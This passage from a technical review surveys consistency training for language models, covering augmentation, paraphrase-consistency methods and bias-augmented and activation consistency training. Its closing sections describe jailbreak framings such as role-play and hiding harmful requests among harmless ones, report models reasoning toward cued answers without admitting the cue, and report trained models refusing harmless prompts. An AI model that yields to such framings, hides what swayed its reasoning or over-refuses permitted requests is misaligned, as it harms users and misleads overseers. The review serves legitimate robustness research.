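1.03 / C^0.268 for the ordinary transformer, and 0.14 / C^0.236 for the equivariant one,

where C is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. The ratio between them falls from 2.3 at the smallest budget, 10¹⁶ operations, to 1.8 at the largest, 10¹⁹, although the difference between the exponents is within the margin of error. According to the first formula, the ordinary transformer would need about 13 times as much computation to halve its error.

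Augmentation made the ordinary transformer as data-efficient as the equivariant one, but it didn't remove the extra computation needed to learn the symmetry. When data were scarce and the networks trained on each example thousands of times, the ordinary transformer did much worse than the equivariant one unless each repetition used a new random transformation. When every example was new, augmentation made no difference, because the data already contained a wide range of positions and directions.

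These budgets are tiny compared with the roughly 10²⁵ operations used for the largest language models at the time. Brehmer and colleagues also measured compute in theoretical operations, and runs with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. In experiments on molecules, *Equivariance by Local Canonicalization* (2025) found that augmentation sometimes worked better than built-in symmetry when data were scarce, although models with built-in symmetry improved faster as the data grew.

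A comparison can also be unfair if only one network averages over transformations at run time. In *Measuring the Symmetry–Data Exchange Rate* (2026), a network with built-in symmetry reached the target error for groups of three or more rotations, but an augmented network never did. However, the network with built-in symmetry averaged over all the rotations whenever it made a prediction. When the augmented network did the same, it performed equally well.

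### Exact symmetry from many networks

In *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles*, Gerken and Kessel (2024) proved an early version of the result that augmentation gives exact symmetry on average over many training runs. Their proof covers infinitely wide networks that start from random weights and train on every transformed copy of the data. The average is symmetric at every stage of training and for every input, including inputs unlike the training data. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) extended the result to networks of ordinary width.

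The proof uses the fact that such networks make predictions by comparing a new input with the training examples. Rotating both inputs in the same way doesn't change their measured similarity, so rotating the new input is equivalent to rotating all the training examples in the opposite direction. Since the training set already contains every rotation of each example with the same target, this only reorders the examples, and the average prediction stays the same.

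Gerken and Kessel trained up to 10,000 networks to predict the energy of a five-by-five grid of magnetic spins, whose energy doesn't change when the grid is turned by 90 degrees. The training data included all four rotations. On random inputs far outside that data, a single network's predictions varied across the four rotations by about 82% of a typical energy, while the average over a large ensemble of wide networks varied by 0.8%.

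A second test used networks trained on rotated pictures of clothing to classify rotated handwritten digits. The table shows how many rotations of a digit received the same label as the upright version, which is included in the count.

| | 4 rotations | 16 rotations |
|---|---|---|
| Augmented network | 3.41 | 12.77 |
| Average of 100 augmented networks | 3.85 | 15.24 |
| Built-in symmetry | 4.00 | 15.08 |

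The network with built-in symmetry fell short of 16 because rotating a picture by less than 90 degrees blurs its pixels. The ensemble matched it there but needed 100 training runs and 100 predictions per picture. Averaging one network over the 16 rotations would take less computation. The theorem also doesn't cover fine-tuning, where every copy starts from the same pretrained weights.

### Symmetries shown for only some kinds of input

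Training data rarely include every transformation of every kind of input. In *On the Ability of Deep Networks to Learn Symmetries from Data*, Perin and Deny (2024) tested whether a network can learn a symmetry from some classes and apply it to another. They trained three common types of network on pictures of handwritten digits rotated to eight angles, but left out the upright pictures of one digit. The networks did well on new pictures in the familiar poses but much worse on upright pictures of that digit, and training for more than 1,000 passes through the data did not help.

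Their explanation also starts from wide networks that predict by similarity. Suppose a network should output +1 for a 5 and −1 for a 3, and each digit has N evenly spaced rotations. Under some simplifying assumptions about how the pictures are arranged, the error on a single missing picture is

(1/λ_N) / (the mean of 1/λ).

The values λ are the eigenvalues of the table of similarities between all the pictures. Each measures the strength of one pattern in that table, and λ_N measures the strength of the pattern that alternates between the two digits. The error is small when the two digits look different and when neighbouring rotations of one digit look alike.

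We can work this out by hand if each digit has only two poses, upright and upside down, and the upright 5 is missing. Let b be the similarity between the two poses of one digit, and a the similarity between any 5 and any 3. The eigenvalues are 1 + 2a + b, 1 − b (twice) and λ_N = 1 − 2a + b.

| Similarity of poses (b) | Similarity of digits (a) | Error | Prediction for the missing 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
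| 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.53 | +0.47, correct |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.51 | −1.51, wrong |

In both cases the network has seen the 3 in both poses. If it could learn from this that turning a digit upside down doesn't change what it is, it would recognise the 5 in the second case too. Instead, its prediction depends on which training pictures look most like the new one. Adding more angles helped in the experiments, because each missing pose then had closer neighbours, but accuracy improved gradually and the networks never suddenly learned the general rule. Building the right symmetry into the network avoids this problem. Perin and Deny show that their formula gives zero error for shifted pictures if the network's architecture ignores shifts.

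Lyle and colleagues similarly found that invariance learned on digits did not carry over to clothing. *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance* (2022) also surveyed 410 image classifiers and found them less equivariant on test pictures than on training pictures, and less still on unfamiliar kinds of picture. But in that survey, larger models, more data and better training improved equivariance more than one architectural change designed to improve it. Language models learn from far more varied data than Perin and Deny's networks, which may be why leading models changed so few answers when researchers shuffled the law school test. Still, there is little reason to expect training against one kind of cue to fix another, and BCT did not reduce positional bias.

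Built-in invariance to option order carries over to new datasets. Egressy and Stühmer fine-tuned Gemma 2B on ARC-Challenge and tested it on common-sense questions with five options, in 24 of the 120 possible orders. The ordinary version averaged 57.6% and answered 35.7% of questions correctly in every tested order. Set-LLM, the version with built-in invariance, scored 63.4% in any order. Augmentation can match built-in symmetry in how much data a model needs, and come close to it in consistency on familiar inputs. For unfamiliar inputs, a developer who needs the same answer in every order should change the architecture or average over all orders at run time.

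## Experiments on rewording and formatting

Unlike option orders, rewordings form no complete list, so a developer has to train on a sample of them or vote over one. Three measures describe how well this works:

- Agreement is the probability that two wordings of the same question, picked at random, get the same answer.
- Accuracy is the share of correct answers over all questions and wordings.
- Worst-wording accuracy is the share of questions that the model answers correctly in every tested wording.

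Suppose a model correctly answers nitrogen to four of five wordings of the gas question and answers oxygen to the fifth. Its accuracy is 80%, its agreement is 60% (12 of the 20 ordered pairs of answers match) and its worst-wording accuracy is zero. A model that always answers oxygen has perfect agreement and scores zero on the other two measures.

Worst-wording accuracy also depends on how many wordings the tester tries. In *Hallucination-R1*, Yu, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write rewordings that cause errors. When they tried one rewording of each factual question GPT-5 had originally answered correctly, it failed on 9.9% of the questions. When they tried five, it failed on at least one rewording for 26.0% of the questions.

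### Writing rewordings and checking their meaning

Usually one language model writes candidate rewordings and another rejects those that change the meaning. Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency*, did this for instructions to a simulated robot. Claude Opus 5 wrote 2,000 candidates for 40 tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 compared each one with the original. A second filter measured how similar the two texts were. Together the filters rejected 118 candidates, 115 of them because of Sonnet's judgments. Sonnet rejected one candidate for replacing careful placement with "drop", although its similarity score was 0.93 out of 1.

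One of the researchers then read the 240 rewordings used in the tests and decided that 78 of them (32%) changed the task, although the judge had passed them all. The researcher may have been too strict. The set may also have contained more errors than usual because the researchers kept the rewordings that differed most from one another.

Yu and colleagues found a similar tension between variety and meaning. According to their judge, Qwen3-8B preserved the meaning 98.7% of the time, but many of its rewordings were near copies of the original. Qwen2.5-3B's rewordings were more varied but preserved the meaning only 64.7% of the time. The researchers trained this smaller model in two stages, first rewarding rewordings that kept the meaning and differed from one another, then adding a reward for rewordings that caused a wrong answer. Rewordings that the judge rejected received no reward. After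 training, the model preserved the meaning 87.5% of the time according to the judge, and 83% according to people who checked a sample. The judge's accuracy is very important because changing a question's meaning is an easy way to cause a wrong answer, and the model is rewarded for any such change the judge misses.

If rewording a prompt changes its meaning and nobody notices, a model can look inconsistent in a test when it was right to change its answer. Training on such prompts pushes the model towards giving the same answer even when the answer should change.

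### Training towards the majority answer

Hejabi, Rahmati and colleagues (2026), in *Flip-Flop Consistency*, avoided generated rewordings by using existing prompt templates, with 4 to 15 for each dataset. Their method trains on the model's own majority answer:

1. The model answers a question under every template.
2. If more than half of the templates lead to the same answer, that answer becomes the target. Otherwise, training skips the question.
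3. The first loss raises the probability of the target under every template.
4. The training program ranks the templates that voted for the target by confidence, meaning how far the target's log-probability exceeds that of its strongest rival. The most confident ones, at most two to seven depending on the dataset, become a reference group.
5. The second loss pulls the model's probabilities under all the other templates towards the reference group's average. This affects dissenting templates and uncertain members of the majority, and the pull is stronger when the gap is larger. A further term brings the reference group itself closer together.

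If the model confidently gives the same answer with every template, no prediction has to be moved toward a different answer, so only the first loss and the term for closeness within the group apply.

The earlier method of Zhou and colleagues trained a model to give matching predictions for pairs of prompts. Hejabi and colleagues prove that this pulls the predictions for every wording towards their overall average. It can therefore push in the opposite direction to Flip-Flop Consistency, which targets the majority answer. Suppose only oxygen and nitrogen are plausible answers to the gas question, and five wordings give oxygen probabilities of 0.7, 0.6, 0.55, 0.2 and 0.1. The average is 0.43, so matching pairs would favour nitrogen. Flip-Flop Consistency would target oxygen, which wins the vote by three to two. With a reference group of two, it would pull the other three wordings towards an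 oxygen probability of 0.65.

The model might answer a second question correctly in four of five wordings. If training succeeds completely, it will give the majority answer to both questions in every wording.

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 50% | 100% |
| Accuracy | 60% | 50% |
| Worst-wording accuracy | 0% | 50% |
| Correct in at least one wording | 100% | 50% |

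Accuracy falls because the model loses two correct answers on the gas question and gains only one on the second question. Worst-wording accuracy rises because the model now answers the second question correctly every time.

Hejabi and colleagues tested the method on 11 datasets, which include judging whether one sentence follows from another and choosing the best ending for a story. They measured accuracy with F1, which combines how often the model's labels are right with how many true cases it finds. These are the averages for Qwen2.5-3B:

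| Training | Agreement | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.9% | 47.5 |
| Matching pairs | 66.5% | 48.9 |
| Majority target, first loss only | 78.5% | 55.9 |
| Flip-Flop Consistency, both losses | 78.5% | 56.5 |

Nearly all of the improvement came from training on the majority answer. The second loss raised F1 by about half a point and did not raise agreement. With Llama 3.2 3B, the full method raised agreement by 14.2 points and F1 by 8.0.

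The method worked best where the majority answer was usually right. On StoryCloze, a story-ending task, the majority answers had an F1 of 89 before training, and training raised the model's F1 from 85.4 to 96.3. WiC, a task of judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, is a real case like the worked example. The majority answers had an F1 of only 1.2 on this task. Training raised Qwen's agreement from 85.0% to 87.0% but lowered its F1 from 11.5 to 10.0. Llama's agreement rose from 59.5% to 65.1%, and its F1 fell from 35.4 to 29.8.

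But the model can improve even when the majority answers are often wrong. On HellaSwag, which asks for the most likely continuation of a text, the majority answers had an F1 of 37.8, yet the model's F1 rose from 35.4 to 70.3. The majority answers and the model were scored on different sets of questions, so their scores aren't strictly comparable. Still, the model seems to have done more than copy its targets. Perhaps the correct targets shared a pattern that it could learn, while the wrong ones were too inconsistent to learn from.

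Training Qwen on five or ten templates also generally improved its F1 and agreement on five others, and training on more templates usually helped. When Qwen was trained on one dataset and tested on another, F1 rose in 74 of 80 combinations and agreement in 64. These combinations exclude training on WiC and the two other datasets where the method had worked poorly, so they probably overstate how well it transfers.

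Although the losses use no correct answers, Hejabi and colleagues used labelled questions to choose which version of the trained model to keep. They also report how much F1 varies between templates rather than accuracy on the worst wording, and F1 can stay the same even when individual answers change.

### Training on correct answers

When correct answers are available, a trainer doesn't have to trust the majority answer. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models via Consistency Alignment* (Zhao, Yan and colleagues, 2024) introduced an early method for language models with two stages. The first fine-tuned a model on reworded instructions paired with the same response. In the second, the model wrote several responses to each input and was trained to prefer the better ones, without human preference ratings. According to Hejabi and colleagues, a 13-billion-parameter model trained this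 way gave more consistent answers than GPT-4.

Yu and colleagues used their difficult rewordings for a simpler kind of augmentation. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on reworded questions from SimpleQuestions, a dataset of factual questions, each paired with the original correct answer. Four generators then wrote up to eight usable rewordings of each test question. Each cell shows the result before and after fine-tuning.

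| Generator of the test rewordings | Accuracy | Worst-wording accuracy | Correct in at least one wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hallucination-R1 | 21.2% → 26.4% | 6.1% → 16.9% | 38.3% → 35.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 21.6% → 26.3% | 5.7% → 18.3% | 42.0% → 36.0% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.2% → 26.7% | 6.3% → 18.7% | 41.2% → 35.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 24.5% → 27.4% | 10.8% → 19.1% | 40.8% → 35.9% |

Worst-wording accuracy rose for every generator. Two of the gains were larger than the gain on Hallucination-R1's own rewordings, so the model hadn't just learned that generator's style. On PopQA, a factual dataset not used in fine-tuning, worst-wording accuracy rose by 3.3 to 4.5 points and ordinary accuracy by 1.4 to 2.7.

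The values in the last column fell in every case. Faghih and colleagues found that models often answer at least one paraphrase of a question correctly. They interpret this as a sign that the model has the knowledge but retrieves it unreliably. If so, fine-tuning made retrieval more reliable for some questions and eliminated occasional correct answers to others. Some of those answers may also have been lucky guesses.

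Yu and colleagues compared the fine-tuned model only with the original one. A model fine-tuned on the same questions in their original wording might have improved too, for example by learning what kind of answer the dataset expects. Their results therefore don't show how much of the gain came from the rewordings.

### Adding an agreement term

A trainer who has the correct answers can also penalise a model for changing its answer when a question is reworded. Sadanandan and Behzadan (2026), in *Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models*, first used only this penalty to train a model that answers yes-or-no questions about chest X-rays. The model learned to say "yes" to everything, and its accuracy fell to the level of random guessing. They then added a loss on the correct answers. The share of questions whose answer changed with the wording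 fell from 14.6% to 4.4%, while accuracy went from 84.2% to 82.3%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

The added loss trained the model to answer both wordings correctly, which is ordinary augmentation, so the improvement doesn't show that the agreement penalty was necessary. Li and colleagues compared the effects of augmentation and an agreement penalty separately, using OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter model that turns a camera picture and an instruction into robot movements. Its developers had fine-tuned it on ten tasks with only one wording for each. Li and colleagues trained it for another 2,000 steps on the same demonstrations and varied only the instructions.

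Two of the versions were trained with an added penalty for differences between the model's action probabilities under the original instruction and under a paraphrase, given the same picture. These versions learned equally from both instructions, so their closest comparison is augmentation with paraphrases half of the time. The last column shows the change in success when a paraphrase replaces the original instruction, with its 95% confidence interval.

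| Further training | Success, original wording | Success, paraphrase | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 47.6% | −38.0 (−44.8 to −31.2) |
| Original wordings only | 82.8% | 50.8% | −32.0 (−38.8 to −25.2) |
| Paraphrases only | 81.6% | 83.6% | +2.0 (−4.0 to +8.0) |
| Half paraphrases | 82.4% | 78.4% | −4.0 (−10.0 to +2.0) |
| Half paraphrases, penalty weight 0.1 | 81.2% | 82.4% | +1.2 (−4.4 to +7.2) |
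| Half paraphrases, penalty weight 1 | 84.4% | 81.6% | −2.8 (−8.0 to +2.4) |

Augmentation removed nearly all of the loss, but extra training alone did not (second row). The penalty added no detectable benefit. The version with a penalty weight of 1 did 2.0 points worse on paraphrases than the version trained on paraphrases only (−7.2 to +3.2), and 2.4 points worse on paraphrases from a set that no version had trained on (−8.0 to +3.2). Each figure comes from only 250 attempts, so a benefit of up to about three points is still possible.

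The penalty might be redundant because augmentation already trains the model to take the same correct action under both instructions, which makes its action probabilities similar across them.

*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports a better result for a model that scores a robot's progress on a task. Training combined a loss on the correct scores with a penalty on how much the model's scores varied across paraphrases. Both consistency and accuracy improved substantially, though some of the improvement could again have come from the correct scores rather than the penalty.

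Li and colleagues also checked whether their augmented model still responded to changes in its instructions. When they gave it the instruction for a different task, it completed the original task only 2.8% of the time, so it still responded to large changes. But when they made smaller changes, using paraphrases that their human reader had judged to change the task, it did the original task almost as often as with the original wording. The model may have become too invariant, or the reader may have been too strict.

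Voting among paraphrases was a poor substitute for training. The researchers ran the original model on three paraphrases at every step and chose the action closest to the other two. This method succeeded 53.2% of the time, compared with 47.6% for one paraphrase and 85.6% for the original wording. The paraphrases shared errors that voting couldn't remove. Li and colleagues had considered training a model on actions chosen by such a vote, but dropped the idea because those actions were worse than the ones the original instruction produced. Training on the voted actions would have had the same problem here.

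### Rewarding consistency without correct answers

Some transformations reverse the correct answer, which makes a consistency reward more informative. In *The Art of Interrogation*, Uscidda, Tintore Gazulla and colleagues (2026) used such transformations to train models on true-or-false questions about objects in pictures, such as "Is the chair closer to the camera than the table?"

| Transformation | Effect on the correct answer |
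|---|---|
| Rewording the question | None |
| Changing the picture's colours | None |
| Cropping the picture but keeping the objects | None |
| Mirroring the picture | Reverses answers about left and right |
| Replacing "closer" with "further", or a similar swap | Reverses the answer |
| Swapping the two objects in the question | Reverses the answer |

The training program applies a random combination of these changes, in which two reversals cancel out, and rewards the model if its two answers match or differ as they should. With rewordings alone, a model that always says "true" would earn the reward every time. Here it earns the reward only half of the time, because half of the pairs should have different answers.

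Like any measure of agreement, the reward doesn't measure whether answers are correct. A model can earn the full reward by following a bad rule, such as treating whichever object is lower in the picture as closer. The method therefore relies on the model starting out right more often than wrong.

Random guessing could also earn a high reward. The program samples eight answers to each of the two prompts and pairs them. If it paired them at random, a guessing model would be consistent half the time. Uscidda and colleagues instead choose the pairing with the fewest consistent pairs. Suppose the answers should differ, and the model says "true" five times out of eight for one prompt and four times out of eight for the other. The program can match four "true" answers with each other and three "false" answers with each other, leaving only one pair that earns the reward. This pairing reduces the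 average reward for guessing from 0.5 to about 0.2. It also improved the larger model's final accuracy to 76.8%, compared with 74.7% for random pairing.

The table shows average accuracy on four kinds of question about indoor scenes.

| Model | Before training | Consistency reward | Reward for correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 58.2% | 74.1% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 63.4% | 76.8% | 79.6% |

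The consistency reward produced more than four fifths of the improvement that training on correct answers did. It also carried over to outdoor driving scenes, where accuracy on the trained kind of question rose by 14.7 points, compared with 15.6 for training on correct answers. When the researchers trained the larger model on all four kinds of question together, accuracy was 83.8% with the consistency reward and 86.5% with correct answers. Reversing a random 20% of the correct answers lowered the second figure to 82.6%, so a consistency reward can be better than unreliable labels.

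Some of the improvement may have come from learning to answer in the required format, which both kinds of training rewarded separately. In a related test on counting two to five objects, the untrained model scored 0.1%, far below chance, so it must usually have failed to give a usable answer. The experiment also needed some labelled data, because Uscidda and colleagues used measured object positions to remove questions whose answers were too close to call. This probably left questions that were easier to answer consistently.

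Many text questions can be reversed in a similar way. For example, swapping the gases in "Is there more nitrogen than oxygen in the air?" changes the answer from yes to no. A trainer could include such pairs alongside ordinary rewordings so that a model can't earn the full reward by always giving the same answer.

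## Experiments on framing: training towards the answer to a clean prompt

Bias-augmented consistency training (BCT) teaches a model to give a wrapped prompt the response it gave to the clean one, while activation consistency training (ACT) teaches it to match the activations it had on the clean prompt. Both have made models harder to sway with a user's opinion. BCT has also made some models much better at resisting jailbreaks, which are framings that get a model to fulfil a harmful request it would refuse if asked plainly. But some of those models then refused harmless requests more often.

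### One question through BCT

Chua, Rees and colleagues (2024), in *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought*, developed BCT to correct how GPT-3.5 responded to cues in a prompt that pointed to a wrong answer. The model often wrote step-by-step reasoning in support of that answer without mentioning the cue. The researchers read 1,040 responses that had followed a cue, some from GPT-3.5 and some from fine-tuned versions of it. For seven of the nine kinds of cue, none of the responses mentioned it.

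BCT has three steps:

1. The model answers the clean question.
2. A program adds a cue that favours one of the options, chosen at random.
3. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the answer from step 1 when the model sees the prompt from step 2.

In one training question, Jane thinks today is 11 March 2002, but it is 12 March, and the model has to give the date a week ago. GPT-3.5 took 12 March as today's date, subtracted seven days and chose option D, 5 March. The program then added "If you ask me, my answer would be E" to the prompt. Option E was 6 March. Fine-tuning paired this new prompt with the original reasoning and the answer D.

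The loss is the usual one for fine-tuning. For a target response with tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

−Σ log p(yₜ | wrapped prompt, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).

Because the targets are random samples of the model's responses, the average loss over many samples is lowest when the model's probabilities on the wrapped prompt equal its original probabilities on the clean one. In the earlier gas example, nitrogen had a probability of 0.7 in the plain question and 0.4 when the user favoured oxygen. BCT would move the 0.4 towards 0.7 rather than 1.

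Because the program picks the suggested option at random, the suggestion is sometimes correct. If it were always wrong, the model could learn to avoid whatever the user suggests, which would be another way of depending on the cue.

Chua and colleagues used about 10,000 of these pairs, half with step-by-step reasoning and half with direct answers. They added 10,000 ordinary instructions with GPT-3.5's own responses to preserve the model's ability to follow instructions. They did not need to know the correct answer at any step.

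### Trained and untrained cues

The researchers trained the model only on prompts with suggested answers, then tested it on new datasets with nine kinds of cue. Their main measure was the biased reasoning rate, which is how much more often a model picks a given wrong answer when the prompt hints at it than when it does not. Before training, GPT-3.5 picked the wrong answer 35.5% of the time when the user suggested it and 12.5% of the time without the suggestion, a rate of 23.0 points. After BCT, it picked the suggested wrong answer 15.6% of the time, which lowered the rate to 3.1 points, a reduction of about 86%.

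A control model shows how much of this came from fine-tuning in general. It was also trained on GPT-3.5's own answers, but these were paired with clean prompts, so its training data contained no cues to ignore. In the table, a ratio of 1 means that training made no difference.

| Cue | Rate before training | Ratio, control | Ratio, BCT |
|---|---|---|---|
| User suggests an answer (used in training) | 23 | 0.72 | 0.14 |
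| Same question appears earlier with a wrong answer | 36 | 0.78 | 0.29 |
| User asks "Are you sure?" after a correct answer | 50 | 0.78 | 0.34 |
| Black square marks correct options in the examples, then a wrong one | 52 | 0.66 | 0.41 |
| Irrelevant fact about one option | 14 | 0.87 | 0.42 |
| Examples suggest judging bets by their outcome | 34 | 0.97 | 0.73 |
| Model has to explain a wrong answer inserted as its own | 33 | 0.95 | 0.74 |
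| Argument for a wrong answer | 67 | 1.08 | 0.89 |
| Order of two responses being compared | 51 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Average of the eight untrained cues | 43 | 0.88 | 0.63 |

On the untrained cues, BCT reduced biased reasoning by 37% on average. The control reduced it by 12%, so most but not all of the improvement comes from learning to ignore suggestions. Chua and colleagues saw no obvious pattern in which cues showed improvement. They suspect that arguments still swayed the model because it copied their flawed steps, whereas most of the other cues only draw it towards a particular answer.

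Varying the cue in training made a large difference. The researchers had GPT-4 write 64 rewordings of the suggestion, added negative versions such as "I don't think the answer is B", and changed where it appeared in the prompt. When they trained on a single version, the average reduction on untrained cues fell from 37% to 20%. A model that always sees the same sentence can learn to ignore only that sentence, and is more likely to learn a general rule if the cues vary. The negative versions and changes of position may have contributed to the difference, along with the rewordings.

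BCT did not make GPT-3.5 less sensitive to order. When the model judged which of two responses followed an instruction better, swapping the responses changed its choice 51% of the time. Chua and colleagues suggest that BCT teaches a model to ignore explicit biasing text, which this task doesn't contain. As with any reordering, there is also no clean version of the prompt to learn from.

Training could still reduce position bias. The model never trained on swapped responses, and training on shuffled options has made other models less sensitive to order. The 51% is also hard to interpret, because a judge that chose at random would change its choice half of the time. Some of the changes may therefore be random rather than the result of a preference for one position.

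Training against suggestions also failed to make the model more consistent across rewordings of the question. Chua and colleagues gave each model ten versions of every question and measured the entropy of its answers, which is zero if all ten are the same. The entropy was 1.01 bits for GPT-3.5 and 1.10 bits for both the BCT model and the control.

Transfer between cues may also depend on the model. *Consistency Training while Mitigating Obfuscation via Rate Matching* (Imran, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) used BCT to train two models on one cue, a misleading argument. The average effect of five other cues fell for Llama 3.1 8B but not for gpt-oss-20b. Both models also became less likely to mention cues that still swayed them.

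### Effects on reasoning and accuracy

Some biased reasoning contradicts its own conclusion and is easy to catch, but some is internally consistent and might convince a reader who doesn't know the answer. In one example, GPT-3.5 generated an argument that a falling stock of capital goods promotes economic growth, because it may mean that businesses are investing in newer technology.

Chua and colleagues rated the coherence of responses to MMLU exam questions without knowing which model had written them. Responses that reasoned coherently towards a biased answer made up 27.2% of GPT-3.5's total, 21.9% of the control's and 15.1% of the BCT model's. BCT reduced these responses without anyone judging the reasoning during training, whereas a method that rewards reasoning that human reviewers find convincing could have reinforced them.

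Training on direct answers alone also reduced biased step-by-step reasoning on the untrained cues by 30%, compared with 37% when half of the training responses included reasoning.

BCT almost closed the accuracy gap between wrapped and clean prompts. GPT-3.5 was right 61.7% of the time on clean questions and 48.0% when the user suggested a wrong answer. The BCT model was right 59.4% and 59.0% of the time, respectively. The small fall on clean questions probably isn't due to the cues, because the control model scored 59.9% on them.

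The BCT model showed some sign of excessive invariance. On tasks that require a model to repeat a user's mistakes, such as copying a text without correcting its small errors, its accuracy fell from 52.4% to 45.0%. The control's accuracy also fell, to 49.5%, so fine-tuning in general explains part of the loss. Chua and colleagues suggest that the BCT model had learned to ignore instructions that only looked misleading.

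### Matching activations

Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025), in *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, introduced ACT, which trains on prompts alone and needs no responses. It compares activations in the residual stream, the running list of numbers for each token that every layer reads and adds to. The loss is

E[‖h(wrapped, θ, t, l) − h(clean, θ₀, t, l)‖²].

Here h is the list of activations at token position t and layer l, and θ and θ₀ are the model's current weights and its weights before training. The double bars with the square mean the sum of the squared differences, and E is the average over layers and the positions being compared. For example, if the list were (2, 1) for the clean prompt and (2.5, 0) for the wrapped one, the loss at that position would be 0.5² + 1² = 1.25.

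The clean activations always come from the original weights, and training treats them as constants. Because they are fixed, the model can't lower the loss by producing the same activations for every prompt.

The two prompts have different lengths, so ACT compares activations over the longest run of tokens that both prompts end with. Suppose the wrapped prompt is "A math expert usually answers (B). What is 2 + 2? (A) 4 (B) 5", and the clean prompt is the same without the first sentence. The shared ending is then the whole question. Its activations differ between the two prompts because those in the wrapped prompt can also depend on the sentence about the expert.

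When Irpan and colleagues tried to match activations at every position, the model's behaviour became unstable. Matching only the ending that the two prompts share solved this, but when the cue comes last, that ending may be no more than the token or two that close the prompt. ACT still made jailbreaks that add text at the end less successful.

Before training, the researchers tested whether matching activations would help. They ran Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, on a clean question and recorded its activations. They then ran it on the same question with a suggested wrong answer and overwrote its activations with the recorded ones, a technique called activation patching. The model avoided the suggested answer 86% of the time, up from 49%. Patching a single layer raised the figure to only 65%.

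Irpan and colleagues say in one place that they patched the whole prompt and in another that they patched the shared ending. The difference affects how to interpret the 86%, because patching the whole prompt also overwrites the cue, which ACT never does. Either way, ACT did not reproduce the full effect of patching, since the same model avoided the suggested answer 64% of the time after training.

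### Sycophancy in Gemma and Gemini

Irpan and colleagues compared BCT and ACT with two other methods on four Gemma models and on Gemini 2.5 Flash with its extended reasoning turned off. All four methods used Chua and colleagues' training questions.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains on pairs of responses and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse one. Here the better response was the model's answer to the clean prompt and the worse was its answer to the wrapped prompt. The remaining method was ordinary fine-tuning on GPT-3.5's old answers from the BCT experiments. Each cell gives the percentage of questions on which the model avoided the user's wrong suggestion, followed by its accuracy on MMLU without suggestions.

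| Model | Before training | BCT | ACT | DPO | GPT-3.5's answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 48.9 / 61.0 | 61.7 / 61.6 | 64.0 / 58.6 | 72.0 / 60.9 | 61.8 / 52.8 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 70.4 / 76.9 | 80.0 / 78.7 | 82.4 / 77.7 | 71.9 / 77.2 | 70.3 / 77.3 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 62.1 / 65.9 | 74.0 / 66.0 | 73.3 / 66.5 | 66.1 / 65.3 | 64.0 / 65.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 67.8 / 81.4 | 79.5 / 82.3 | 80.1 / 83.3 | 72.5 / 82.9 | 73.0 / 79.7 |
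| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 86.0 / 90.3 | 89.2 / 89.1 | 86.7 / 87.8 | 73.0 / 89.6 | 81.4 / 66.4 |

BCT and ACT did about equally well on the Gemma models and mostly kept or slightly improved the models' accuracy. DPO was the best method for the smallest model but made Gemini considerably more sycophantic. On Gemini, BCT helped a little and ACT barely changed anything.

These percentages aren't adjusted for the wrong answers a model would have given anyway. Before training, Gemma 3 27B was wrong on 18.6% of clean questions, so if its errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, it would pick each 6.2% of the time. It actually picked the suggested wrong option 32.2% of the time, an excess of 26.0 points. BCT reduced the excess by 44%, to 14.6 points. The same estimate gives reductions of 33% to 45% for the other models. All these reductions are well below the 86% for GPT-3.5, although the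 tests differed.

### Jailbreaks and harmless requests

For the jailbreak experiments, Irpan and colleagues took harmful requests from an existing dataset and wrapped them in various ways, such as asking the model to play a role or hiding the request among harmless ones. They gave each model both versions and kept the pairs in which it refused the clean request but fulfilled the wrapped one, which left between 830 and 1,330 examples per model.

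They tested the trained models on two sets of jailbreaks (ClearHarm and part of WildguardTest) and two sets of harmless prompts that look harmful (XSTest and part of WildJailbreak). These are the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash. The older responses came from its predecessor, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

| Training | ClearHarm, jailbreaks that worked | WildguardTest, jailbreaks that worked | XSTest, harmless prompts answered | WildJailbreak, harmless prompts answered |
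|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 47.2% | 89.5% | 98.1% |
| BCT | 2.9% | 8.4% | 77.9% | 73.1% |
| ACT | 52.2% | 24.0% | 81.4% | 95.2% |
| DPO | 3.5% | 8.1% | 83.7% | 63.8% |
| Older responses | 11.2% | 13.9% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

BCT stopped nearly all the ClearHarm jailbreaks, but the model also refused about a quarter of the harmless WildJailbreak prompts. The XSTest result is less certain because that set had only 86 prompts, and the 95% confidence intervals before and after training overlap. The harmless prompts in both WildJailbreak and XSTest were chosen to resemble harmful ones, so the model would refuse a much smaller share of harmless prompts in ordinary use.

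The training data probably encouraged over-refusal. The filter kept only requests that the model had refused when asked plainly, so every target was a refusal, and a model that refused everything would fit the data perfectly. A fixed reference prevents a model from learning to give the same answer to every prompt only if the recorded responses differ, as they did for the multiple-choice questions.

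Developers usually add training examples in which the model answers harmless prompts that look suspicious. Irpan and colleagues left these out to compare the methods on their own, and they expect that including them would solve the problem of needless refusals. They also report that other BCT settings caused fewer needless refusals but reduced jailbreaks less.

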